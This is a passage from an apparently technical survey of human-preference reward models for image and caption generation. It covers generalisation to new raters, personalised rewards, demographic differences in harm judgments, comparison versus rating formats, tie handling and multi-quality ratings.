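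| Version of the reward model | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| With individual identity | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without individual identity | 71.2% | 71.9% |

With individual identity, accuracy was 2.5 points lower for new raters, close to InstructGPT's drop of 2.8. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, though this may be due to chance, since there were only 27 new raters for the generated images. An ordinary reward model is more like the version without identity, because it doesn't use the rater's identity. These results suggest that an ordinary image reward loses little accuracy with new raters from the same pool.

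InstructGPT's reward models also had no information about who was judging, yet their accuracy fell by 2.8 points on held-out raters. One possible reason is that each model was trained on judgments from about 32 people, whereas the PAM∃LA training set alone has 156 raters. With more raters, each person's habits have less influence on the reward. But one study used text and the other images, so this explanation is only a guess.

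Accuracy drops more from known to new raters when people disagree. Maerten and colleagues selected pairs of images on which raters had made opposite choices. A reward that gives everyone the same answer can only match chance on such pairs. The full version was right 61.4% of the time for known raters but only 55.2% for new ones. Fifteen ratings from a new person are evidently a much weaker guide to their taste than a full history.

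They may not add much on ordinary pairs either. HPSv3, which uses no information about individual raters, predicted the 27 new raters' preferences on PAM∃LA with 64.3% accuracy, and the full version reached 66.3%. But 66.3% was the best result from 11 settings for handling new raters, and the researchers seem to have compared these settings on the test set. The worst setting gave 63.7%, slightly below HPSv3.

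Most other recent studies that identify raters test whether a system can adapt to one person. *Premier* (2026), for example, trains on 1,000 users and tests on 50 others, but it evaluates a personalised generator, which learns each new user's taste from eight examples. Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) claim in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* that their preference model generalises to unseen users, and illustrate this with a new user whose taste resembles a training user's. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) holds out 50 votes from each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users and trains on their other votes, so it tests new choices by known raters.

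### What the datasets record about raters

Such tests are scarce partly because researchers can't group votes by rater in several of the main datasets. The table draws mostly on an overview by Maerten and colleagues.

| Dataset | Raters | Votes or ratings linked to individual raters? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's dataset | Hired team | No |
| HPD v2 | 57 | No |
| MHP, used for the reward model MPS | Crowdworkers | No |
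| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 web users | Yes, by anonymous identifier |
| PIP | 3,115 | Yes, with one rating per image |
| PIGBench | 75 | Yes |
| PAM∃LA | About 200 | Yes |
| FLICKR-AES (photographs) | 210 | Yes |
| PARA (photographs) | 438 | Yes |
| LAPIS (artworks) | 552 | Yes |

The missing identifiers matter most for HPD v2. Its 57 raters made about 798,000 choices, or about 14,000 each on average. Since one team judged both the training and test images, HPS v2's high accuracy on that test set could depend partly on the team's habits, and outside researchers cannot check this without the identifiers.

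Researchers could run the check on Pick-a-Pic. Fitting PickScore takes less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors, so repeating it for five groups of users would take an afternoon. They would have to remove prompts that users in different groups share, and a person with two accounts might still end up in two groups. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that Pick-a-Pic was meant to capture general preferences and contains little distinct variation between users. So a reward could perform almost as well with new Pick-a-Pic users and still fail for people whose tastes differ more.

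## What happens when the new raters have different tastes?

A reward model loses only a few points of accuracy when the new raters come from the same pool as the original ones, but it can lose far more when their tastes differ. You may not be able to predict this from the original votes, because an average looks the same whether people disagree at random or because they like different things.

### Noise and taste

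In a hypothetical group of 100 raters comparing photographic and painterly images of the same subjects, 70 choose the photographic image 95% of the time, and the other 30 choose the painterly image 95% of the time. Photographic images then win 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes scores photographic images ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, above painterly ones.

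This reward correctly predicts 95% of the majority's choices but only 5% of the minority's. The usual checks don't reveal this, because the reward correctly predicts that photographic images will win 68% of the votes, and no reward that gives everyone the same answer could be more accurate. If a developer used it to choose between the two styles, the thirty people who like painterly images would always get a photographic one.

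Now suppose that no rater has a fixed taste and each of the 100 picks the photographic image 68% of the time. The vote totals and the fitted reward stay the same, but the reward now correctly predicts 68% of each rater's choices.

Researchers can tell the two cases apart by comparing repeated judgments from the same person. A rater's choices on two such pairs favour the same style 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time on the panel with two tastes, but only 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time on the panel without fixed tastes. To separate taste from noise, researchers therefore need several votes from each person on similar pairs and a record of who cast each vote.

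If 30 of 100 new raters prefer photographic images and the other 70 prefer painterly ones, the old reward, which favors photographic images, is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Group differences in judgments of harm

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured how groups of people differ when they judge generated images, though they asked about harm, not taste. Their dataset, DIVE, has 637 raters from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, spread about equally over 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater saw about 50 of the 1,000 images with their prompts, and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. Each image received ratings from people in at least 20 of the groups.

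DIVE's images came from a public challenge to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The researchers favoured images on which raters trained in safety policy had been evenly split, so DIVE contains many borderline cases. Groups of raters probably differ less on ordinary images.

Even on these images, the average differences between groups were small. When raters scored the harm to themselves, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black and a White rater the probability was 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups and about a quarter of a standard deviation if scores followed a bell curve. For the youngest and oldest raters it was 0.503. When people estimated the harm to others, the three probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502. Overall agreement among raters was only 0.24 on a scale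 like Krippendorff's alpha, so most of the disagreement must lie within these groups.

Groups of raters stood out more when Rastogi and colleagues combined age with race. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The value was 1.04 for the youngest raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but about 1.4 for young Black raters, which a study that recorded only age would have missed.

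A small average gap can also hide large gaps on particular images. The researchers simulated an ordinary safety review by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images about bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining raters would probably have passed. A reward fitted to the pooled average would tend to score those flagged images as safe.

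Training may also make raters judge images differently. The policy raters missed many of the images about bias that DIVE's raters found harmful, but they missed fewer of the violent or sexually explicit ones. This pattern could come from the policy they had learned or from their own backgrounds, which Rastogi and colleagues did not know. The comparison also used the higher of each DIVE rater's two harm scores, which makes the policy raters look more lenient.

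One simple remedy would be to tell an AI judge whose view to take. The researchers prompted a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate the images as a member of a given group. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with that group's scores, against 0.024 when the prompt named no group. But the plain prompt barely predicted anyone's scores, and naming a group helped all groups by a similar amount, so the gain may have little to do with how groups differ. Naming the wrong group in the prompt would show whether it does.

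### Personal taste in photographs

Much of the evidence on individual taste comes from photographs. *Personalized Image Aesthetics* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2017) introduced FLICKR-AES, the collection that Rodríguez-Pardo and Bilen later used. Five workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk rated each photograph from 1 to 5. For 111 of the 210 workers, the researchers subtracted each photograph's average score from the worker's score and checked whether the differences varied with the photograph's content or style. One worker scored landscapes above the average and crowds below it. Another favoured symmetry and marked down pictures of people.

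The simulated raters used for comparison gave scores that were the average plus random noise. All 111 workers showed stronger patterns than these simulated raters. Small samples could explain some of this, because chance patterns are stronger in them and some workers had rated fewer than 200 photographs, compared with 1,000 for each simulated rater. But the average worker had rated 1,550, so small samples can't explain the result for everyone.

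The researchers then trained a model on the average scores from 173 workers and tested it on the other 37 workers' ratings of new photographs. Its average rank correlation with a new worker's ratings was 0.514, which means that much of what it had learned carried over.

Next, they used some of each new worker's own ratings. A separate model fitted to these alone did worse than the shared model, with a correlation 0.176 lower even after 100 ratings. They did better by keeping the shared score and learning only how far the new worker tended to depart from it, using ten numbers for the content of a photograph and ten for its style. This raised the correlation by 0.006 with ten ratings and by 0.039 with 100.

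Later work suggests that even these gains may be hard to get. *Scaling Up Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Task Vector Customization* (2024) lists the same method at 0.524 after 100 ratings, below the 0.553 that the original gains imply. The two figures may come from slightly different data, since Rodríguez-Pardo and Bilen couldn't reproduce the original split exactly. The 2024 paper also lists a newer method, USAR-PPR, at 0.521 after ten ratings and 0.544 after 100.

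Goree, Khoo and Crandall challenged the idea that personal taste is a predictable departure from a shared average in *Correct for Whom?* (2023). They showed 165 new people pairs of photographs from another dataset, AADB, which had published quality scores, and asked which photograph they enjoyed more. People could also answer that they had no preference. Each person judged 20 pairs that everyone saw and 80 that nobody else saw. The published scores predicted 42.7% of the answers on average, ranging from 28.75% for one person to 57.5% for another.

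Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's taste much better than others', but the range is weak evidence for this. Both ends of the range are multiples of 1/80, so each person's figure presumably comes from their 80 separate pairs. With so few pairs, chance alone would spread the figures for 165 people from about 28% to 57%, even if the scores suited everyone equally well.

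The published scores also correlated weakly, at 0.27, with scores the researchers derived from the new choices. But most photographs appeared in only about three of the new comparisons, so the derived scores are very noisy. The new raters also judged enjoyment, while the published scores measured aesthetic quality.

They also tested personalisation by fitting the personal part of Ren and colleagues' model to each participant's answers on the 20 common pairs. Average accuracy on the other 80 pairs hardly changed, but the standard deviation of accuracy across people doubled from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5.5 points, so the personal fit must have raised accuracy for some people and lowered it for others by a similar amount.

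Participants' personal characteristics did little to predict whether the published scores matched their answers. A regression on age, gender, race, education, first language and the properties of the photographs explained 2.3% of the variation, and none of the personal characteristics was significant. However, most participants came from a mailing list at one American university, so the sample could reveal little about cultural differences. These can be large, as in Wong and colleagues' study, where raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur did not agree at all about which faces looked contented.

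### Fitting a reward to a new person

In the invented panel of 100, if we saw one vote from a newcomer and predicted that they would choose the same style again, we would be right 90.5% of the time, compared with 68% for the shared reward. Real tastes are harder to learn because we don't know in advance which differences between images matter to someone, and any one vote may depend on several of them. Recent methods deal with this by learning most of the reward from many people and only a small part from each new rater.

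PIGReward, from Lee and colleagues, describes that small part in words. A model that handles images and text looks at a few pairs on which the person has already chosen and writes an explanation for each choice. A second model reads the explanations and derives criteria that seem to matter to this person. It then scores two new images on each criterion and adds up the scores. None of this requires training on the new person's votes.

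Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PreferThinker*, use a model with criteria fixed in advance. From images a person liked and disliked, it predicts their preferences in art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation, then scores new images against this profile. Since real histories are scarce, the researchers trained the model on simulated users, drawing each user's likes and dislikes at random from a list of 288 words. Testing on new simulated users only shows whether the model can recover a profile of this form. Real people may like muted colour in portraits but not in landscapes, which a list of favourite words can't express.

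*Personalize at Test Time* represents a person's taste with numbers instead of words. Its method, PAT, scores every image on 50 visual dimensions, which a neural network condensed from about 500 labels for attributes such as palette and mood. A person's reward for an image is a weighted sum of its 50 scores, and only the weights differ between people. PAT fits the weights to the person's votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each weight is a value shared by everyone plus a personal deviation. The fitting penalises large deviations, so the reward for someone with few votes stays close to the shared one.

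Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for the way people use a rating scale. The method was built for language models, whose answers people rate from 0 to 100. It starts with a shared reward r and predicts the score that rater j would give as

α × r + β

Here α is how strongly the rater's scores respond to the reward, and β is how generous or strict the rater is. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one towards the population average. It gives the rater's own estimate the weight

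ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters really differ and V is the variance of the error in this rater's estimate. Suppose that someone's first five scores are 20 points higher than expected on average, that τ² is 100, and that single ratings have a noise variance of 500. V is then 500/5 = 100 and ω is 0.5, so the method adds 10 points to its predictions for this person. If the gap is still 20 points after 20 ratings, V is 25, ω is 0.8 and the correction is 16 points.

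The table compares results with and without the personal part. A rater counts as new if none of their judgments was used to train the shared part.

| Method and test | New raters? | Shared reward | With personal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 100 ratings each | Yes | Correlation 0.514 | 0.553 |
| PIGReward on PIGBench | Yes | 67.9% accuracy | 84.9% |
| PIGReward on Pick-a-Pic | Unclear | 59.9% accuracy | 63.8% |
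| PAT on Pick-a-Pic | No, only new image pairs | 69.5% accuracy | 77.1% |
| PEBS on text | No, only new ratings | Average error 25.5 points | 23.3 points |

PIGReward's 84.9% on PIGBench is the most striking result for new raters. Lee and colleagues recruited the raters for this test separately, and each ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four images. But the test seems to be very small. 84.9% is 45 correct out of 53, and nearly all the other accuracies in that comparison are multiples of 1/53 or 1/106. The standard error is about five points with 53 comparisons and would be about 3.5 with 106. The researchers also removed image sets on which people seemed unlikely to disagree, which gives a personal reward more room to help than it would have on ordinary images.

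On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward leads the best general reward model by only about four points. Lee and colleagues describe their training and test samples as strictly disjoint but do not say whether the two sets share users. They also report 51.0% for PickScore, far below the 70.5% that Kirstain and colleagues measured on their own test, so the PIGReward comparison probably understates how well general reward models perform.

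PAT's gain of 7.6 points was measured on users whose other votes had helped train both the shared part of the model and their own weights. Of these 631 people, 390 had supplied more than 60 training pairs, so the result is little evidence of how well PAT would work for a newcomer. A winning image on Pick-a-Pic stays for the next comparison, so a user's training and test pairs could also share an image unless the researchers split the data by prompt. Another test used PAT to steer a generator towards each user's taste. The resulting images won 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary ones, but GPT-5.5, given a description of each user, picked the winners in place of the users themselves.

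For PEBS, the clearest test on new people uses the shared reward before any correction. Raj trained this reward on the choices of 1,113 people, and it predicted those of 278 others with 64.00% accuracy. The correction can't improve this accuracy because, as long as α is positive, it never changes which of two answers has the higher predicted score. It can only bring predicted scores closer to a person's real ones, and correcting only for how generous or strict each rater is achieves most of that improvement. Some stable differences between raters are therefore differences in how they use the scale, which wouldn't affect which of two images they choose.

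### One reward or several?

A shared reward makes the best use of scarce data. A new rater has cast no votes, and a personal reward fitted to very few votes can do worse than the shared one. PEBS, for example, was worse than the shared version with around three ratings and better with five or more. Supporters of personal rewards can reply that the two can be combined. Methods such as PAT and PEBS start with the shared reward and depart from it only as evidence about the person builds up.

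That does not guarantee a benefit for each person. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and Raj warns that pulling estimates towards the average can be unfair to people whose views really are extreme, especially if they have given few ratings. It is also hard to tell who is worse off. With 50 test pairs per person and an accuracy near 77%, as in PAT's test, the standard error of one person's accuracy is about six percentage points, so a developer could show that personal rewards help on average without knowing whether they help any particular user.

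The argument for several rewards is that an average serves a minority of raters badly. The measured gains from personal rewards are mostly small, such as the 0.039 that Ren and colleagues got from 100 ratings, which favors a shared reward. But these gains are averaged over all images, including many on which everyone agrees and a personal reward has nothing to add, so they should be larger on contested images. On such images, Maerten and colleagues' personal reward beat chance by about 11 points for known raters but only about 5 for new ones. This is better evidence that raters need personal rewards than that one can be fitted quickly to a new rater.

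Using a separate reward for each demographic group would avoid the need for a history of each rater's judgments, but the evidence that this would work is poor. Personal characteristics explained almost nothing in Goree and colleagues' study. When Raj checked six of them, only gender was related to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. The best argument for group rewards comes from DIVE, where some groups consistently noticed harms that others missed. Even there, knowing someone's group does little to predict how they will rate a particular image.

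It also matters who will see the image. Someone making a picture for their own wall has good reason to want a reward that fits their own taste. A safety filter or a public poster needs one decision for everybody, so if each group has a separate reward, someone still has to combine them and settle the disagreement. A majority rule would pass the images that only South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged. A rule that blocks an image whenever any group objects would catch them, but would also block more images that most people find harmless. Collecting more votes can show how large each group of objectors is, but people still have to decide how much its objections should count.

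## What does a side-by-side comparison show that single ratings do not?

Some raters are stricter than others, so two people who agree about which image is better may still give it different scores. A side-by-side comparison avoids this problem because the same rater judges both images. It shows which image people prefer, often with fewer judgments than single ratings would need, but not whether either image is good.

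### The protocol

A typical comparison of two systems takes five steps:

1. Give both systems the same input, such as a photograph to caption or a prompt.
2. Hide which system made which output.
3. Show the two outputs together, and choose at random which goes on the left.
4. Ask the rater which is better. The form may allow a tie, and may also ask how much better the winner is.
5. Turn each answer into a score for the system under test, undoing the random order, and average the scores.

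Suppose five raters compare a new caption with a baseline caption for one photograph. They use the five-point scale that Seo, Sharma and colleagues used, from −1 (baseline much better) to 1 (new caption much better).

| Position of the new caption | Answer | Score for the new caption |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right slightly better | 0.5 |
| Left | Left much better | 1 |
| Right | Equal | 0 |
| Left | Right slightly better | −0.5 |
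| Left | Left slightly better | 0.5 |

The scores add up to 1.5, so the average is 0.3. If the researchers forgot to undo the random order and always scored the right-hand caption, the same answers would average −0.1.

The random order matters because a rater who can't decide may habitually pick one side. If 20% of raters always pick the left output and the rest are evenly split, a system that always appears on the left wins 60% of the time. With random positions, it wins the correct 50%.

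AI judges can also favour the image on the left. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) describes showing the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge picks a different image each time, the result is a tie. If it picks an image in one order and calls a tie in the other, that image wins. This last rule can produce a false win when the judge favours the left, but such errors should benefit both systems equally often.

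### What comparing cancels and what it hides

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how raters differ in strictness. Three raters judged how well one image matched the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat". They all saw that the match was imperfect, but scored it 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. If one of them had rated this image and another had rated a competing image, the choice of rater could have decided which image won. When one rater compares both images, that person's strictness affects both equally and cancels out.

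Researchers can also correct single ratings by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. This requires many ratings from each rater, and the mix of images must be similar across raters. Comparisons with five answer options may need part of the same correction, since one rater's "much better" can be another's "slightly better".

A comparison also doesn't measure what the two outputs have in common. If both generators draw hands with six fingers, the raters can only choose between two bad hands. A generator that wins 80% of comparisons with a weak baseline may be worse than one that wins 45% against a strong baseline. Comparing outputs for the same prompt doesn't show which prompts a generator handles badly. Comparing outputs across prompts would help, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to compare only outputs for the same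 prompt when fitting a reward model. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people tried a version of this with pairs of captions for different images, choosing the caption that fitted its own image better.

A two-way answer also does not record the size of each difference. Wiles and colleagues imagine that generator A is far better than B on one prompt and very slightly worse on two others, where both images are reasonable. Most people would call A the better generator, but B wins two of the three comparisons. Even the five-way scale would give A scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which average zero.

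### Ties

If two systems often produce the same output, the average score is close to zero however much the other outputs improved. As long as identical outputs score 0,

average score = share of outputs that differ × average score on those outputs

One captioner might change 20% of the baseline's captions and improve those by 0.4 on average, while another changes 80% and improves those by 0.1 on average. Both gain 0.08 across all captions. The second captioner's 0.1 could come from many slight improvements, or from making 55% of the changed captions much better and 45% much worse. Researchers should report how often raters gave each answer, as well as the average, so that developers can distinguish these cases.

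In the captioning study, OffPG, the captioner trained directly on the ratings, gained about four times as much in informativeness as the better Baseline+ system, but it also changed far more of the baseline's captions. By the formula, OffPG's average gain per changed caption was at most 2.5 times as large.

How often raters call a tie also depends on the prompts. Arabzadeh and colleagues had raters compare sets of images from two competitive generators. Raters called 26% of comparisons a tie when the prompts were short photo captions, 17% when they were long descriptions and 12% when they came from real users. A likely reason is that both generators handle simple prompts well. Raters also agreed with each other least on the real users' prompts, so fewer ties didn't mean a clearer result.

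Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. The table shows four ways to summarise 38 wins, 20 losses and 42 ties.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave ties out | Wins 65.5% |
| Count each tie as half a win | Wins 59% |
| Add ties to both wins and losses | Ratio of 1.29 to 1 |
| Require more wins than losses and more wins than ties | No winner |

*Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading* (2026) uses the third rule to compare an image-editing system with four rivals. Without the ties, the ratio in this example would be 1.9 to 1. Each comparison also covers only cases where both systems succeeded. A system that often fails could therefore still do well, so readers also need the success rates, which the researchers measured separately. Wiles and colleagues use the fourth rule, with "unsure" in place of a tie.

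### Which format is more reliable?

*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested four rating formats on ten photographs, each compressed at three levels and sharpened at three levels. In the first format, people saw an image for three seconds and rated it from bad to excellent. In the second, they saw the original and the altered image one after the other and rated both. In the third, forced choice, they saw two versions together and picked the better one. The fourth also asked them how large the difference was, on a continuous scale. Seventeen people completed each rating experiment and eleven completed each comparison experiment, and each person did so three times.

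The four formats produced almost the same ranking of the images, but some needed more judgments than others. The table gives the median number of judgments, across the ten photographs, needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two levels of compression. The last column shows how many photographs most people could judge in half an hour if each had six versions.

| Format | Light or medium compression | Medium or heavy compression | Photographs in half an hour |
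|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 38 | 66 | 32 |
| Rating with the original | 27 | 36 | 17 |
| Forced choice | 26 | 29 | 63 |
| Choice and size of difference | 26 | 48 | 40 |

Forced choice was the most sensitive format overall and the fastest. Mantiuk and colleagues had already corrected the ratings for each person's strictness, so forced choice must have some advantage besides removing those differences. They suggest that it is an easier task. Asking for the size of the difference took longer and didn't improve sensitivity, so offering five answers instead of two may not help detect a difference. But the groups were small, and different people used each format. Mantiuk and colleagues also warn that single ratings may work better when the differences are larger.

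A newer test gives a similar result for artistic quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by comparing them and by scoring them individually. The test covered three categories of painting and five qualities, and experts agreed more when comparing than when scoring in at least 14 of the 15 combinations (the paper gives both 14 and 15). The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour. The researchers think comparison helps most when the criterion is vague, as it often is when people judge generated images.

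Wiles and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They had 40 crowdworkers judge how well images from four generators matched 2,000 prompts, using three kinds of single rating as well as side-by-side comparison. For the single ratings, workers scored the match from 1 to 5, marked each word of the prompt as matched or not, or answered a list of questions about the image. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was above 0.5 for nearly all the single ratings but below 0.5 in 6 of 12 cases for side-by-side comparisons. Wiles and colleagues conclude that side-by-side comparison seems less reliable with the same number of raters.

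That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two alphas measure agreement about different things. Single ratings cover easy and hard prompts together, and raters can easily agree that an image for a hard prompt is worse. Comparing two images for the same prompt removes this source of agreement. Suppose the real differences between images have a variance of 3, of which 2 comes from the prompts, and the noise in a rating has a variance of 1. The reliability of single ratings is then 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If we subtract each rater's scores for two images of the same prompt, the difference has a real variance of 2 and a noise variance of 2, so its reliability is only 0.5, even though the raters are just as careful. Mantiuk and colleagues' test is fairer because it measures how well each format separates the same pairs of images.

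More importantly, Wiles and colleagues found that the rating format can change which model wins. On one set of 1,000 prompts, raters gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 higher scores than Google's Imagen, both on the five-point scale and when marking words, but they preferred Imagen when they saw the images side by side. One possible cause is how raters handled uncertainty. In the word-marking task, 44% of the ratings for Imagen were "unsure", compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

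The formats also give conflicting results for individual images. Even on a subset of prompts that were easier to judge, each kind of single rating predicted only about 71% of the side-by-side choices. Some of the misses must be noise, because each format had only three raters per item. Similarly, in *Generation Navigator* (2026), scores from an AI reviewer that rated each image separately predicted about 70.3% of people's side-by-side choices, excluding ties.

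Researchers can use a small side-by-side test to choose a cheaper format for the main study. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of images enlarged by AI, checked two kinds of single rating against side-by-side comparisons on 50 images. Ratings given without the original image in view matched the comparisons better than ratings given with it, so the study used ratings without the original for the rest of the dataset.

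### From comparisons to a ranking

Comparing every pair of systems becomes expensive as the number of systems grows. Arabzadeh and colleagues compared three generators on 1,500 prompts with three raters each, which took 13,500 judgments at about $0.50 apiece, or $6,750. Ten generators make 45 pairs, so the same test would take 202,500 judgments and cost about $101,000. Single ratings would take 45,000 judgments.

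Mantiuk and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons with a sorting algorithm that picks each pair based on earlier answers. It takes roughly n × log₂ n comparisons for n systems, or about 660 for 100 systems, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950. Most of these comparisons are between similar systems, where extra votes are most useful. The University of Cambridge lecture slides *Assessing image quality* also suggest the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar results.

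The simplest ranking counts each system's wins. The Bradley–Terry formula also accounts for the strength of the opponents, which matters when systems have faced different ones. Both methods give every system a single score, and sorting likewise assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Giving each image a single score can fail to describe a panel's choices even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three images the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. No ranking matches all three majority preferences. A new panel with slightly more raters of one type could have a clear favourite.

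Mantiuk and colleagues note that such circles are common when images are similar. Many of them are noise. If three images are equally good and a coin toss decides each comparison, the results form a circle a quarter of the time. More votes on the same pairs would show whether a circle is real. Noise can also create false winners. If researchers test 45 pairs at the usual 5% threshold and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is about 90%, so they need a stricter threshold for each pair.

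A ranking can also depend on the prompts. If generator A wins 70% of comparisons on portraits and B wins 70% on landscapes, A wins 62% overall when four fifths of the prompts are portraits and 38% when four fifths are landscapes. A developer needs the figure from the mix of prompts that matches what users ask for. Wiles and colleagues found a similar effect in single ratings, where Stable Diffusion XL had the highest average on one prompt set and Google's Muse had the highest on the other.

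### When the reward came from single ratings

OffPG learned from ratings of single captions, but it also did better than the baseline when new raters compared captions side by side. Its benefit therefore didn't depend on how strict the volunteers were, or on the wording and format of the question they answered. The new raters could see an improvement, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have called the captions good.

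A positive average also does not show how well a reward predicts the new panel's individual choices. To learn this, researchers would have to measure the reward's pairwise accuracy on the same comparisons.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Single ratings predicted only about 71% of side-by-side choices in Wiles and colleagues' study, so a reward learned from ratings could miss many of a new panel's choices even if the new raters had the same taste as the old ones. Researchers could check this by having the new panel also rate each output separately, using the original question. If those ratings favoured the trained generator but the panel's side-by-side choices didn't, the change in format would be a more likely cause than a difference in taste.

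## What do separate ratings for separate qualities add?

When two panels prefer different images, they may disagree about what the images are like or about which qualities matter most. Overall choices can't tell us which. Separate ratings can, as we can see by treating an overall judgment as a weighted sum:

overall judgment = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × beauty

Accuracy here means how well the image fits the prompt, and the weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much each quality counts for a given rater. Suppose two raters agree on every score out of 10 for the same two images, but the first has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the second 0.3 and 0.7.

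| | Accuracy | Beauty | First rater's total | Second rater's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Image B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The first rater prefers A and the second prefers B, although they agree on every score.

Now suppose a reward model trained on people like the first rater scores A higher, but a new panel prefers B. If the model also predicts a score for each quality, we can compare those scores with the panel's. If they match, only the weights it puts on the qualities need to change. If it gives B an accuracy of 2 and the panel gives 5, its accuracy score is wrong, and new weights could hide that error but not fix it.

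If a reward model gives only an overall score, we can still run a weaker test using the pairs in which the new panel rates one image higher on both qualities. Anyone who values both qualities should prefer that image, so a reward model that often gets these pairs wrong has failed, whatever the panel's priorities. If it goes wrong only on pairs like A and B, different priorities are the more likely explanation.

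To estimate a rater's weights, researchers can put the weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry formula. A scores 4 points more than B for accuracy and 5 points less for beauty, so

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(4w₁ − 5w₂)))

The first rater's weights give a probability of 79%, and the second rater's give 9%. Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit a set of actual choices.

In a weighted sum, enough beauty can make up for any inaccuracy. But a medical student would reject a diagram of a heart with three chambers, however beautiful it was. A rule that sets a minimum for each quality works better in such cases.

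### Testing a yes-or-no reward on two qualities

Levinboim and colleagues used a rule of this kind when they tested their caption reward model against professionals' ratings of correctness and helpfulness. Three professionals judged each caption in the test dataset, Caption-Ext, which covers 2,700 images. A caption such as "A view of the game from my living room" may be correct but unhelpful, because it describes little of what the image shows. The researchers had asked the volunteers a single question because separate ratings need trained raters and it is unclear how to combine them into one score.

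A caption counted as good if most of the professionals found it at least partly correct and most found it at least somewhat helpful. The reward model then scored the captions and accepted those above a threshold. Two measures describe how well this works:

precision = good captions accepted / all captions accepted

recall = good captions accepted / all good captions

A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The 71% for the reward model and 21% for the image-text baseline are their recalls at 80% precision. If 500 out of 1,000 captions were good, the reward model would accept 355 good captions and 89 bad ones, while the baseline would accept 105 good ones and 26 bad ones. (The paper describes the 71% as the share of all captions that users would see, but by its own formula it is the share of good captions.)

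The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 0.84 for the reward model and 0.76 for the baseline. A perfect model scores 1, and random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of captions that are good. The gap in area looks smaller than the gap in recall partly because the area includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that accepts nearly every caption.

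The threshold for 80% precision came from the professionals' own ratings, so a developer with a new panel would need some of that panel's ratings to set its own threshold. The published curves also combine the two questions, so they don't show whether the remaining errors were mostly incorrect captions or unhelpful ones.

### What one overall score misses

Separate ratings of generated images show that a single reward can capture some qualities much better than others. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three people rate each of about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images from 1 to 5 on plausibility, fit to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. An implausible image might show a hand with six fingers or a floating lamp. For around 85% of the images, the three raters' scores were within one point of each other.

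PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic users' overall choices, had a correlation of 0.35 with ratings of fit to the prompt, 0.13 with ratings of aesthetics and 0.01 with ratings of plausibility. A model trained on the separate ratings reached 0.69 for plausibility, so plausibility was predictable. The comparison puts PickScore at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it was trained to compare images for the same prompt and these correlations compare images across prompts.

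PickScore had a correlation of 0.20 with the overall ratings and 0.35 with the ratings for fit to the prompt. This suggests that the raters' overall judgments depended on more than fit, though it doesn't show how much each quality counted.

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger dataset of 918,315 image pairs, each rated by three people. The raters scored aesthetics, detail and fit to the prompt, then gave an overall score based on these and their own preferences. Its reward model, MPS, takes a list of words for the quality it should judge, such as "light" and "clarity" for aesthetics. A mask then hides the parts of the prompt that have little to do with those words. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

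| Model | Overall | Aesthetics | Fit to the prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
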